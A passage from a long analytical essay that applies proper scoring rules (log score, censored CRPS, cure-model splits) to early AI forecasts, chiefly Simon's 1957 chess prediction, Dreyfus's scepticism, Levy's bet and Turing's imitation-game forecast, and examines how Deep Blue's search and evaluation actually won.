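Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that this is a proper rule when the scorer uses the log density for events that have happened and the log probability of still waiting for those that have not. Their proof assumes that the closing date has nothing to do with when the event is likely to occur. Simon's deadline meets this assumption because he fixed it in 1957, but a closing date chosen by a critic who waits for a bad year for chess programs before announcing the scores would violate it.

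Censoring the CRPS takes more care. One published version stops the calculation at the closing date if the event has not happened, but continues it to infinity if it has. Rindt and colleagues showed that forecasters can improve their scores under this version by falsely claiming that the event is certain to happen by the closing date. The claim avoids the penalty for probability on later dates if the event happens before closing, and adds no penalty if it doesn't. In their constructed example, a false forecast got a smaller penalty (1.65) than the true one (3.88). Jonkers and colleagues prevent this by stopping the calculation at the same date in both cases.

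Under any censored score, the sceptic leads until the event happens, whether or not the scepticism was justified, and no formula can remove this limitation. While everyone is waiting, nobody's score can improve, and it falls most slowly for whoever expected the event least. The sceptic's score can never drop below ln 0.95, or −0.05, however long the world goes without a machine champion.

### What Deep Blue did to the order

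Deep Blue won after 39.5 years. An exponential forecast has density *λ*e^(−*λt*) at *t* years, so its log score is ln *λ* − *λt*. The term −*λt* is the contribution from the wait, and it equals the censored score just before the win. The term ln *λ* is the contribution from the win happening when it did. The sceptic's figures come from the same formulas, with the 5 percent included. The columns are rounded separately.

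| Forecast | Score in November 1967 | Score on the eve of the win | Change when the machine won | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon at 90% | −2.30 | −9.10 | −1.47 | −10.56 |
| Simon at 50% | −0.69 | −2.74 | −2.67 | −5.41 |
| Agnostic | −0.14 | −0.55 | −4.28 | −4.83 |
| Sceptic | −0.01 | −0.02 | −7.80 | −7.82 |

Just before the win, the ranking was the same as in 1967, with the sceptic first and Simon at 90 percent last. The sceptic then lost 7.80, because that forecast had given the win only about one chance in 2,400 of happening in the coming year. This dropped the sceptic to third, behind the agnostic and Simon at 50 percent. Simon at 90 percent had given a win that year the highest probability, but had already lost so much during the wait that it stayed last.

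The final score already includes the first ten years, so it replaces the 1967 score and should not be added to it. The agnostic's 1967 score of −0.14 is the log of an 87 percent chance of a long wait, while its final score of −4.83 is the log of a 0.8 percent chance that the wait would end in one particular year. The drop therefore does not mean that the agnostic became a worse forecaster in 1997. Only the differences between scores in the same column are meaningful. Measuring time in months instead of years would lower every final score by 2.48 without changing those differences.

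Each of those gaps is the log of a ratio of probabilities. The agnostic beats the sceptic by 3.00 because the agnostic gave the actual date 20 times as much probability. The agnostic's lead over Simon at 50 percent is only 0.58, a factor of 1.8, and nearly all of it comes from the first ten years. From 1967 on the two did almost equally well, because Simon at 50 percent lost more while the machine had yet to win but less when it did.

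Simon's CRPS is 32.99 years at 90 percent and 19.73 at 50 percent, and the agnostic's is 14.74. The sceptic's is infinite, because after 1997 the formula keeps adding the square of the probability that the event would still not have happened, and for the sceptic this never falls below 0.95². Gneiting and Raftery note that the CRPS is strictly proper only for forecasts with a finite average, and anyone who gives "never" a real chance has an infinite average wait. The scorer can stop counting on a fixed date, but then the ranking depends on the date chosen. With a cut-off in November 2007, the sceptic scores about 10 and finishes well ahead of Simon at 50 percent, but with any cut-off after about the beginning of 2018 the sceptic finishes behind him. The log score does not have this problem, because it stays the same however long the scorer waits after the event.

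### Separating whether from when

The sceptic's forecast had two parts, a 5 percent chance that a machine would ever be champion and a view about when, if so. Medical statisticians use forecasts of this form for diseases that some patients recover from for good. They write the probability of having had no relapse by time *t* as

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *π*) + *π* *S*ᵤ(*t*)

where *π* is the probability that a patient is not cured and *S*ᵤ(*t*) describes the timing among patients who are not. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) sets out this mixture, and *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026) gives the usual names for its parts, "incidence" for whether the event can happen and "latency" for when. In the chess example *π* is the probability that a machine ever becomes champion, and the "cured" futures are the ones in which none does.

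The density on any actual date is the rate at which *S*(*t*) falls. The constant 1 − *π* does not change over time, so it drops out and leaves *π* *f*(*t*), where *f*(*t*) is the density of the date given that the event happens. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

log score = ln *π* + ln *f*(*t*)

For an event that has happened, the log score is therefore the log of the probability that it would ever happen, plus the log of the density on the actual date, conditional on it happening. The first term scores direction and the second scores timing.

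| Forecast | Whether: ln *π* | When: ln *f*(39.5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon at 90% | 0 | −10.56 | −10.56 |
| Simon at 50% | 0 | −5.41 | −5.41 |
| Agnostic | 0 | −4.83 | −4.83 |
| Sceptic | −3.00 | −4.83 | −7.82 |

Simon's defenders say that he was right about where computers were heading, and his critics say that he was badly wrong about the date. The scores measure both claims. Compared with the sceptic, Simon gains 3.00 for direction, whether he meant 50 percent or 90. Compared with the agnostic, he loses 0.58 for timing if he meant 50 percent and 5.74 if he meant 90. The scoring needs no separate bonus for being right in the end, because the gain for direction comes from the low probability the sceptic gave to a machine champion. If the sceptic had said 50 percent instead of 5, the gain would have been only 0.69. Simon gains nothing for direction against the agnostic, who also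 expected a machine champion.

The split also shows how much overconfidence about dates can worsen a forecaster's score. If Simon's prediction is read as 90 percent confidence in his deadline, a sceptic with the agnostic's timing would have tied with him even after giving a machine champion only about one chance in 300. If it is read as 50 percent, the sceptic would have needed to give a machine champion 56 percent, which is too high for a sceptic. This sceptic is invented, and the figures don't represent what Dreyfus actually claimed about chess.

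Other scoring rules do not split cleanly into separate terms for direction and date. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that the log score is the same whether someone forecasts a combination of events directly or multiplies the probabilities together. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) includes a proof that the log score is essentially the only proper rule that uses only the probability of the actual outcome and adds up consistently when a scorer breaks that outcome into stages. The Brier score for a machine champion by November 1997 is (1 − *πF*)², where *π* is the forecaster's probability that it ever happens and *F* is the chance that it happens by then if it ever does. This score has no separate term for *π*, so the penalty for doubting the direction depends on the forecaster's view of the date.

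The score splits into a part for whether and a part for when only after the event has happened. In 1967 the sceptic's score was the log of 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.871, and the log of a sum does not split into separate terms. After ten years of waiting, nobody could tell whether the event was late or never coming. *A multiple imputation approach to distinguish curative from life-prolonging effects* (2024) makes the same distinction for patients. The likelihood, whose log is the log score, separates into one factor for whether and one for when only if the data record who was cured, and nobody can observe that in a patient who has not relapsed yet.

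### Years or doublings

The differences between forecasters' log scores are the same whether time is measured in years or doublings, even though that choice can change the verdict on a late forecast. Switching from years to the logarithm of years multiplies each forecaster's density by a factor that depends on the date but is the same for every forecaster. At 39.5 years the factor is 39.5, so each score rises by ln 39.5, or 3.68. Du proves that the differences stay the same under any smooth change of scale.

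| Forecast | Log score, in years | Log score, in log years | CRPS, in years | CRPS, in log years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon at 90% | −10.56 | −6.89 | 32.99 | 2.09 |
| Simon at 50% | −5.41 | −1.73 | 19.73 | 0.93 |
| Agnostic | −4.83 | −1.15 | 14.74 | 0.29 |
| Sceptic | −7.82 | −4.15 | Infinite | Infinite |

Switching from years to log years changes the relative sizes of the CRPS gaps. In years, the gap between the two readings of Simon is 2.7 times the gap between Simon at 50 percent and the agnostic, but this ratio falls to 1.8 in log years.

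The order in the table happens to survive the change, but other forecasts can switch places. Suppose one forecaster had named November 1967 for the machine champion and another November 2037, both with complete certainty. In years, the CRPS is 29.5 for 1967 and 40.5 for 2037, so the earlier date scores better. On the log scale the scores are 1.37 and 0.71, and the later date scores better, because 80 years is about one doubling away from 39.5 and ten years is about two. Du found the same kind of reversal with wind power, which depends on the cube of wind speed. For some outcomes, the CRPS gave the better score to one forecast when he measured speed and to the other when he measured power, although the information in each forecast was the same.

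The dependence on scale matters even more when a scorer averages several predictions. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) shows that when errors are proportional to the size of the quantity forecast, differences in CRPS grow with that size but differences in log score do not. If one prediction takes 40 years to come true and another takes one year, the 40-year prediction will dominate an average CRPS measured in years.

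Defenders of the CRPS answer that the log score depends only on the density on the actual date and gives no credit for probability placed close by. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have wanted rules that are sensitive to distance, for much the same reason that they dislike the double penalty for misplaced storms. Du replies that the CRPS does not really reward probability near the outcome either. A forecaster in 1957 might have been sure that a machine would become champion in exactly ten or 70 years, with even odds. The CRPS for this forecast is 15 years if the machine wins in 1967, which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, and also 15 years if it wins in 1997, which the forecaster had ruled out. That is almost as good as the agnostic's score. The CRPS may still be the right choice for someone who has to plan around the average size of an error, but the log score is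 better for judging whether a forecaster saw an event coming when it came.

### How much the numbers depend on the scorer

The final scores run to two decimal places, but the probabilities behind them are guesses. Simon finishes ahead of the strong sceptic if he meant 50 percent, ties at about 78 percent, and finishes behind at 90 percent. The result therefore depends on how the scorer reads a single phrase in a banquet speech, and the honest course is to publish the scores for a range of readings and say where the order changes.

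The exponential shape is also the scorer's choice, and it lowers Simon's score at 90 percent. It implies that his best guess for the machine champion was late 1960, when the probability reaches one half, only three years after the talk. It also implies that if ten years passed without success, he would still be 90 percent sure of success in the next ten, and again in the ten after that. Few people would stay that confident. Suppose instead that Simon gave 90 percent to the first ten years but would have adopted the agnostic's rate from then on if they passed without a machine champion. His score in 1967 is still −2.30, but his final score is −6.99 instead of −10.56, which puts him ahead of the sceptic. Most of his penalty under the exponential therefore comes from an assumption about what he would have believed after a failure, and "within ten years" contains no information about that.

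The exact fulfilment date matters less, since moving it from May 1997 to December 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, leaves the final order unchanged. But under the literal reading, no computer has ever held the title, so the forecast has not yet come true and is still censored. The sceptic would then return to first place, with scores by November 2026 of −0.03 for the sceptic, −0.96 for the agnostic, −4.78 for Simon at 50 percent and −15.89 for Simon at 90 percent.

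Even with all of this settled, one event is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. With these two exponential curves, the agnostic beats Simon at 50 percent whenever the wait is longer than about 29 years. If Simon's probabilities had been exactly right, the agnostic would still have won by luck about 13 percent of the time. Simon would have won about a third of the time if the agnostic's had been exactly right. After seeing a gap of 0.58, someone who began with no opinion about which forecast was better should be at most 64 percent confident that the agnostic's was. Scoring all four of Simon's predictions would not give four times the evidence, because he based them all on the same belief about heuristic programs, and two of them have no agreed fulfilment date.

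## Scoring the sceptics and other early forecasts by the same rules

The method used to score Simon's talk should also work on the 1965 paper by the sceptic Hubert Dreyfus. His forecasts are harder to extract because he set no deadlines, stated no probabilities, and put most of his predictions inside arguments about how people think.

### What Dreyfus said digital computers could not do

His argument rested on three abilities that he thought people had and digital computers lacked. One was fringe awareness. Another was telling what is essential in a problem from what is accidental, and the third was tolerating ambiguity, so that a speaker makes a word only as precise as the task requires. Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to how far they depend on these abilities:

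| Area | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in branches of mathematics with no general decision procedure | Limited |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising distorted patterns | None |

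He concluded that significant developments in the last two areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example. He also thought that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do.

The word "significant" raises the same problem here as "important" did in Simon's theorem prediction. Papert asked whether Richard Greenblatt's new chess program at MIT, which played creditable tournament chess, counted as a significant development. If it didn't count because it wasn't world champion, Dreyfus was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and had no reason to call researchers deluded for aiming at ordinary competence. If it did count, his way of locating the limit had failed almost at once.

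One claim in the paper is precise enough to test in a minute. Dreyfus quoted an argument by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the reviewer of machine translation, about the sentence "The box was in the pen", which comes from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. Readers know that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer work this out. Dreyfus agreed, and added that even if someone stored all the relevant facts, no machine could search such a long list in time. Current language models translate the sentence correctly, so this forecast is false.

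### Two claims that need separate scores

Dreyfus claimed both that the methods of the 1960s would not produce intelligent machines and that no digital computer would ever be intelligent. Only the second claim rules out success with better programs. He made it explicitly in a 1967 article, quoted by Papert, in which he accepted that some information-processing device could be intelligent, since the brain was one, and denied only that a digital computer could be.

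The narrower claim held up well for language and perception. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, describes the approach Dreyfus attacked as treating intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by formal rules, and dates its dominance from the 1950s to the early 1980s. Researchers wrote such rules for decades without producing a good general translator, and the systems that now translate well learned from enormous numbers of examples. The claim held up badly for chess, where Deep Blue won mainly by searching ahead, as programs already did in the 1950s. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, consider this only partly true, because Deep Blue also drew on 700,000 stored grandmaster games, which Dreyfus had not foreseen. That is a fair qualification, but Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov without the search.

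The broader claim is wrong. Digital computers have beaten the best human players at chess and go, and they translate, answer riddles and recognise faces in poor photographs. Dreyfus's defenders could reply that the newer programs are neural networks, which spread what they learn across billions of numerical connections, and that these are the different kind of machine he was waiting for. The paper gives this reply some support. It quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as saying that translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer", one that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. That is quite a good description of a neural network. But neural networks run on digital computers, so Dreyfus was wrong to assert that such machines "could not be digital computers". Shannon's forecast survives because he said only that a different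 type of computer "may" be required.

The broader claim has no date, so it has no lateness ratio. A single counterexample could refute it, and one came in chess after about 31 years. The partial-credit rules give some credit to a late success, but no timing credit to a "never" that fails. Someone who said in 1965 that no machine would be chess champion for 25 years would have been right, and could have used nearly all of Dreyfus's evidence.

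### Whether he ruled out machine chess

Dreyfus denied for the rest of his life that he had called machine chess impossible. The day after Deep Blue won, The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer hosted him and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett said that 30 years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could play chess, and that he was now moving the goalposts. "I never said that computers couldn't play chess", Dreyfus answered. He said his much-quoted line that no program could play even amateur chess had described the state of the field in 1965. He added that he had said from the beginning that chess was a formal game, which computers could in principle play at world championship level.

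Martin and Williams checked this against the paper and found it literally correct. Dreyfus wrote that a computer can in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and that chess is such a problem. In a popular story, Dreyfus declares that no computer will ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams traced this story to his account of one game that a program lost to a child in 1960.

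But Dreyfus also listed chess among the "uncomputable" games. He conceded that a computer could in principle work through every possible line of play, and Martin and Williams cite Shannon's estimate that a machine examining a million positions a second would need 10⁹⁰ years to do so. To conclude that chess was beyond computers in practice, Dreyfus also had to rule out both a mathematical shortcut, like the one that exists for nim, and programs that use rules of thumb to choose which moves to examine. According to Martin and Williams, he gave no general argument against a shortcut. He thought the rules of thumb would fail because experts cannot put what they know into rules.

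Dreyfus's reply shows that he didn't say "never", but it doesn't turn the 1965 paper into a forecast that a machine would win. No reader of a paper that calls chess uncomputable would have thought a win likely. His reply puts him with the agnostic, but his table puts him closer to the invented sceptic, who finished 3.00 behind the agnostic on the logarithmic score. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, would score only the original text because, they argue, people misremember their own forecasts as better than they were. That is the right rule for Dreyfus, and for Simon's memory of his music prediction.

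In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's chess program, MacHack, at MIT, and it beat him easily. SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the moves under Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. Papert wondered whether Dreyfus would have bothered to state it if he had known that a strong program was about to appear.

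Mac Hack's win over Dreyfus is very weak evidence of how close machines were to the world championship, because it was one game against a weak player. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and the chess coach who analysed the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) thought he was a beginner. The loss does count against his claim that the field had stalled. He had written that programs had barely improved in nine years, and within two more years one of them could beat him. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books found this more interesting than the 1960 game against the child, a story Dreyfus kept retelling.

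### The outsider and the Dartmouth researchers

Armstrong and his co-authors compared Dreyfus with the people who had launched the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten researchers spend two months of the summer working on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves.

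Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge both documents as a careful reader would have at the time. Such a reader would have trusted the Dartmouth proposal over Dreyfus, "and yet reality was completely opposite". The Dartmouth organisers had built computers and written programs, so they had had direct feedback about what machines could do. They had also broken the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient. Dreyfus had no background in computing, contradicted the experts and relied mostly on his own judgment. But the tasks in the proposal turned out to be far harder than its organisers thought, while Dreyfus correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of language. Armstrong and colleagues fault him mainly for pushing his conclusions to extremes.

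The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the Dartmouth proposal was a plan for one summer, so it could fail within months, while Dreyfus's paper made a claim about all digital computers that could stand for decades before anyone refuted it. Second, anyone who answered "not soon" to every hopeful proposal of the period would also have beaten the Dartmouth group, without understanding anything about language or chess. Armstrong and colleagues do credit Dreyfus's reasons as well as his conclusion, but they published in 2014, and the evidence against his broader claim has grown a great deal since then.

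### Other forecasts with dates

In 1960, Herbert Gelernter forecast that machines would start proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The fulfilment date depends on which theorem a scorer finds interesting, but even 1990 would give a lateness ratio of 10, far worse than that of Simon's chess forecast.

Short forecasts did badly in pattern recognition too. Dreyfus repeated Bar-Hillel's report that in August 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler predicted a device that would read a whole page at a glance in about two years. In 1976 Ray Kurzweil introduced a machine that read ordinary printed books aloud. If that machine fulfilled the forecast, the wait was more than 18 years, a ratio of about 9. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, who collected failed forecasts, passed on a more cautious estimate of five years. By the same test, its ratio was more than 3.

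David Levy forecast in the other direction. In August 1968, when he was Scottish chess champion, he bet McCarthy and other researchers at even money that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert later joined McCarthy's side. Nobody sensible takes even money on an outcome they think less than 50 percent likely, so Levy must have put the chance of a successful program below one half and his opponents above it. Simon never gave any such indication of probability. In 1978 Levy beat the strongest program of the day, Chess 4.7, by 3½ to 1½ and collected his winnings. Deep Thought beat him 4 to 0 in December 1989, about 21 years after the bet. Levy's forecast was still correct because it covered only the first ten years, and Simon still missed his deadline even though Deep Blue eventually won.

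In 1976 Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, which proved right with little more than a year to spare. From the same evidence, he also made an undated forecast, that an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Deep Blue's success proved that wrong 21 years later.

Computer experts could also be too pessimistic about chess. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) wrote that after Kasparov's victory in 1996 he had told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. It took 15 months. If "many" means ten, he was wrong by a factor of eight, or three doublings, which is a bigger error than Simon's two doublings in the other direction. McDermott admitted his mistake in print within days, which few of the optimists did.

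Alan Turing's forecast is the hardest of these to resolve, although he worded it carefully. In 1950 he described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. He thought that in about 50 years it would be possible to program a computer to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, so the machine has to fool the interrogator at least 30 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues give this figure in their introduction, but even they shorten the forecast a few pages later to an AI passing the Turing test by 2000, which sounds much more demanding.

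The first well-known claim of success came in June 2014, when a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges in London that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, ran a larger experiment using Turing's arrangement of one interrogator, one human witness and one machine, with five minutes of conversation. When instructed to play a shy young person familiar with internet slang, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73 percent of its games. Without those instructions it passed in 36 percent, still above Turing's threshold.

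Critics objected that five minutes of small talk with untrained interrogators is a poor test of intelligence. They may well be right about what the test measures, but Turing's forecast specified five minutes and an average interrogator, so the objection doesn't affect whether it came true. A better objection is that Turing specified a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, roughly 125 megabytes, and the models that succeeded in 2025 need thousands of times as much. A literal scorer can say that nobody has yet done what he predicted. Most would count the forecast as fulfilled in 2025, for a wait of 74.5 years and a ratio of 1.5, or in 2014, for a ratio of 1.3. Either ratio is much better than Simon's record. In 1952 Turing made a separate forecast on BBC radio for a harder test, saying it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

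### The forecasts that drop out of the sample

Averaging these ratios would not show how late early AI forecasts typically were, because the list leaves out the worst ones, those that still have not come true. We cannot calculate a final ratio for an event that has not happened, and people remember Simon's chess prediction partly because a machine did eventually win.

A small invented sample shows the size of the effect. Ten people each predict a different event within ten years, and a scorer looks back after 80 years. Six of the events have happened, after 5, 10, 20, 20, 40 and 40 years, and four have not. The averages in the table are calculated in doublings and converted back to ratios.

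| Forecasts included | Number | Average lateness ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those fulfilled after the deadline | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| All those fulfilled | 6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| All ten, with 80 years as the wait so far for the other four | 10 | At least 3.2 | 4 |

Leaving out the four unfulfilled forecasts cuts the average ratio from at least 3.2 to 1.8. The true average could be far higher than 3.2, because these four forecasts are censored, meaning that only a minimum wait is known for each. If one of the events never happens, the average has no upper limit. The median is more useful here because the two middle forecasts in the full list both have a ratio of 4, so the median stays at 4 whatever happens to the unfulfilled four.

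Selecting only late successes introduces a second error, in the opposite direction. The top row excludes the two forecasts that met their deadlines, so forecasters as a group look worse there than in the second row. The two errors partly cancel in this sample, but there is no reason to expect them to do so in a real one.

The scoring date also affects the result. After 30 years, only four of the ten events had happened, and their average ratio was 1.2. By year 80, the average had risen to 1.8, though the forecasts were unchanged. The slowest successes enter the average only when they happen, so a recent set of fulfilled forecasts will always look more punctual than an old one.

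The remedy is to choose forecasts by a rule that ignores whether they came true. For Simon, that means counting all four predictions, along with his 1965 claim that computers would do any human task by 1985. It also means including forecasts by others, such as Minsky's 1967 forecast, reported by Brey, that all of AI's important goals could be reached within a generation. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar for Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). They split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, gave nine volunteers the list in random order, and told them to count anything that had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments and judged 42 percent of them true or weakly true, 46 percent false or weakly false, and the rest impossible to classify. Assessments that Kurzweil himself commissioned had given him scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out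 of 147.

Even a full list of published forecasts underrepresents people with nothing striking to predict, because they seldom publish. Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, of which only 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Researchers who privately thought the question unanswerable gave no date, so these figures don't reflect their view.

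### Baselines and skill

A 42 percent success rate means little until one knows how hard the predictions were. The usual way to find out is to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple forecast that needs no expertise. Weather forecasters, for example, have to do better than the average rainfall for the time of year. For a score on which lower is better and zero is perfect, the comparison is

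skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has a skill of 0, and one who does worse than the baseline has a negative skill.

Suppose four forecasters are asked in November 1957, 1967, 1977 and 1987 whether a machine will become world chess champion in the next ten years. If Deep Blue's match counts as the fulfilment, the correct answers are no, no, no and yes. The baseline forecaster always gives a probability of 0 percent, the optimist 90 percent and the sceptic 5 percent. The fourth forecaster follows computer chess and gives 5, 10, 20 and 60 percent. Each forecaster's score is their average squared error.

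| Forecaster | Average score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimist | 0.61 | −1.44 |
| Sceptic | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Follower of computer chess | 0.05 | 0.79 |

The sceptic is almost exactly right three times out of four but has hardly any skill, because the baseline was right on the same three occasions. In 1987 the baseline had a perfect record, so nobody could have beaten it. The scores could not distinguish a forecaster who knew something about chess from one who always said no until there was a success.

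Dreyfus and Levy were both right about the ten years after they spoke, and so was the baseline. It still took some judgment to see that the baseline was the best forecast in a field full of optimists, where leading researchers were predicting faster progress. But their success is not evidence that either of them could tell which problems would be solved and when.

Turing's threshold should also be compared with a baseline. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements into questions, and interrogators took it for the human 23 percent of the time. Turing's threshold of 30 percent is only seven points higher, so a program could pass it with a fairly modest improvement on ELIZA. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, well above both figures.

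Dreyfus's table of four areas offers a fairer test of his insight, because it implies an order. If he was right about what makes a task hard for computers, they should have mastered the simple formal tasks first and the non-formal ones last. The order roughly held. Machines could read printed pages by 1976, a checkers program won a world title in 1994, and chess followed in 1997 and go in 2016. Good translation of ordinary language also came late, though IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues use puns and riddles, five years before computers mastered go.

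For the games, however, ranking by the average number of legal moves gives the same order as Dreyfus's, without any theory of human thought. Papert put that number at about seven in checkers and 30 in chess, and go has a couple of hundred. Papert had argued that checkers and chess differed only in degree, and computers won the two titles three years apart, which suggests he was right. Dreyfus did better on language, which he put in the hardest area. Ten years earlier, the Dartmouth organisers had listed it among the problems on which a summer's work might bring a significant advance.

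## Checking whether a prediction came true for the reasons given

Like Dreyfus's ordering of the games, Simon's chess prediction could have come true even if his theory was wrong, because a machine could have become champion in a way he didn't expect. He said in 1998 that he would make the predictions again for the same reasons, so it is fair to ask whether those reasons had much to do with Deep Blue's win.

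### The reasoning behind the 1957 forecast

A chess player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, so looking two moves ahead for both sides means examining about 810,000 lines of play. Masters instead notice a few promising moves and ignore the rest, and Simon and Newell believed that a computer could do the same once researchers had found the rules of thumb that masters use. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, describes their chess program as the first that aimed to imitate the style of human grandmasters. Simon and Newell also saw such programs as work in psychology. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a theory of problem solving should explain which processes people use and which mechanisms perform them.

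Simon later estimated that a human player almost certainly never examines more than 1,000 branches before choosing a move. In three minutes, JOHNNIAC could have spent 2,700 operations on each branch. On this theory, the computers of 1957 were already close to fast enough, and the ten years were for working out the rules and writing the program. That may be why the deadline seemed reasonable to him.

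The 1958 remark about "moderate extrapolation" fits this picture, although the passage Dreyfus quotes does not mention the chess title. Newell, Shaw and Simon said there that they were relying on their experience with "the heuristics of logic and chess", so a scorer can be fairly safe in inferring that the remark applies to the chess prediction.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

A 30-processor IBM computer controlled Deep Blue's 480 custom chess chips. Its designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give its average speed as 200 million positions a second. A later IBM paper by Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu gives a measured average of 126 million for the longer searches in the 1997 match. At the measured speed, the machine examined about 23 billion positions in three minutes.

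Deep Blue first used this speed to examine every possible line to a depth of about 12 half-moves, or six moves by each side. Even 23 billion positions would not be nearly enough for that without alpha-beta, a method that skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level. If a second move loses a rook to one reply, the program can ignore all the other replies, because the second move is already worse. The result is the same as if it had examined everything. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Simon and Newell among several people who invented the method independently, so Simon could claim a small part in Deep Blue's search.

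Deep Blue also followed some lines much further. Human masters tend to keep calculating when a player has only one good reply, and the designers wanted the machine to do the same. They had learned this from a correspondence game in which a human, Mike Valvo, clearly saw further ahead than Deep Thought. Their program gave each side credit for forced moves, in steps as small as a quarter of a half-move. Once a side had more than two half-moves of credit, the program extended the search along that line. In tests on two positions from the match, the designers estimated that some lines reached about 40 half-moves.

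The chip could recognise about 8,000 features, and it scored the position at the end of each line by adding up the values of those it found. Most were ordinary chess knowledge. For example, a rook is worth more on a file with no pawns in its way, and Deep Blue gave it about half of that bonus if a pawn of its own colour blocked the file but might soon leave it by capturing something. The designers considered this feature critically important in the second game, which Kasparov lost. They chose most of the values by hand, with help from grandmasters. Automatic tuning of the values for the pawns that shelter the king showed that the designers had set them too low.

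### Did brute force win?

The day after the match, on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer, Dreyfus said that Deep Blue had won by "brute force meaningless calculation". He thought this worked only because chess is cut off from the rest of life, so a fast enough computer can run through the possibilities. In everyday life, nobody can list the possibilities, and people have to see what is relevant. On this reading, Deep Blue's win was an achievement in calculation but not evidence for Simon's theory of thought.

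Many others agreed about the method, including people who had no objection to AI. Yasser Seirawan, an American grandmaster, credited the victory to "brute calculating ability". A 1997 commentary in the Washington Examiner said programs designed to emulate human thinking had been "a bust at chess". In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview with Horgan three weeks after the team lost the 1996 match, Hoane said techniques for mimicking human judgment had "failed miserably", and the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project was not AI.

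Simon and Toshinori Munakata disagreed in their half of the August 1997 article by Seirawan and colleagues. They pointed out that Deep Blue was only about twice as fast in 1997 as in 1996. Each extra half-move of depth multiplied the work by four or five, so doubling the speed added less than half of one. Yet every grandmaster who watched noticed that the machine played differently, and especially that it could adapt to different kinds of position. Simon and Munakata concluded that most of the improvement must have come from chess knowledge: a large store of openings, better judgment of positions, and the ability to recognise patterns and weigh features differently in each.

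The designers' account supports Simon and Munakata on this. After 1996, the designers decided that the search was good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation. Games played by small versions of the machine provide a rough check. Before the 1996 match, a version with 24 chips scored 2½ points out of 6 against three grandmasters. Before the 1997 match, another version with 24 chips scored 3 out of 4 against two other grandmasters. The new chips were only about a quarter faster, but they had the new evaluation. Ten games against different opponents are weak evidence, but the result is what Simon and Munakata would have expected.

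They were also right that the search was selective. The designers found that extending the search along forced lines reduced its full-width depth by about two half-moves. If each half-move multiplies the work by four or five, a search without these extensions would have needed only about a twentieth of the positions to reach the same full-width depth. The other nineteen-twentieths were in lines the program had selected for deeper search, so "brute force" is a poor description of how the machine spent most of its time.

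But explaining why Deep Blue improved between 1996 and 1997 doesn't explain why it won. The 1996 machine already examined 50 to 100 million positions a second, and was level with Kasparov after four games. Adding knowledge improved that machine, but the same knowledge might not have won on a slow one. Deep Blue was also selective in a quite different way from a human player. It examined every line to a minimum depth, to guard against simple mistakes, and then looked further at some of them, whereas a master ignores most lines from the start. Simon and Munakata accepted that Deep Blue's basic strategy was "not meant to imitate a human".

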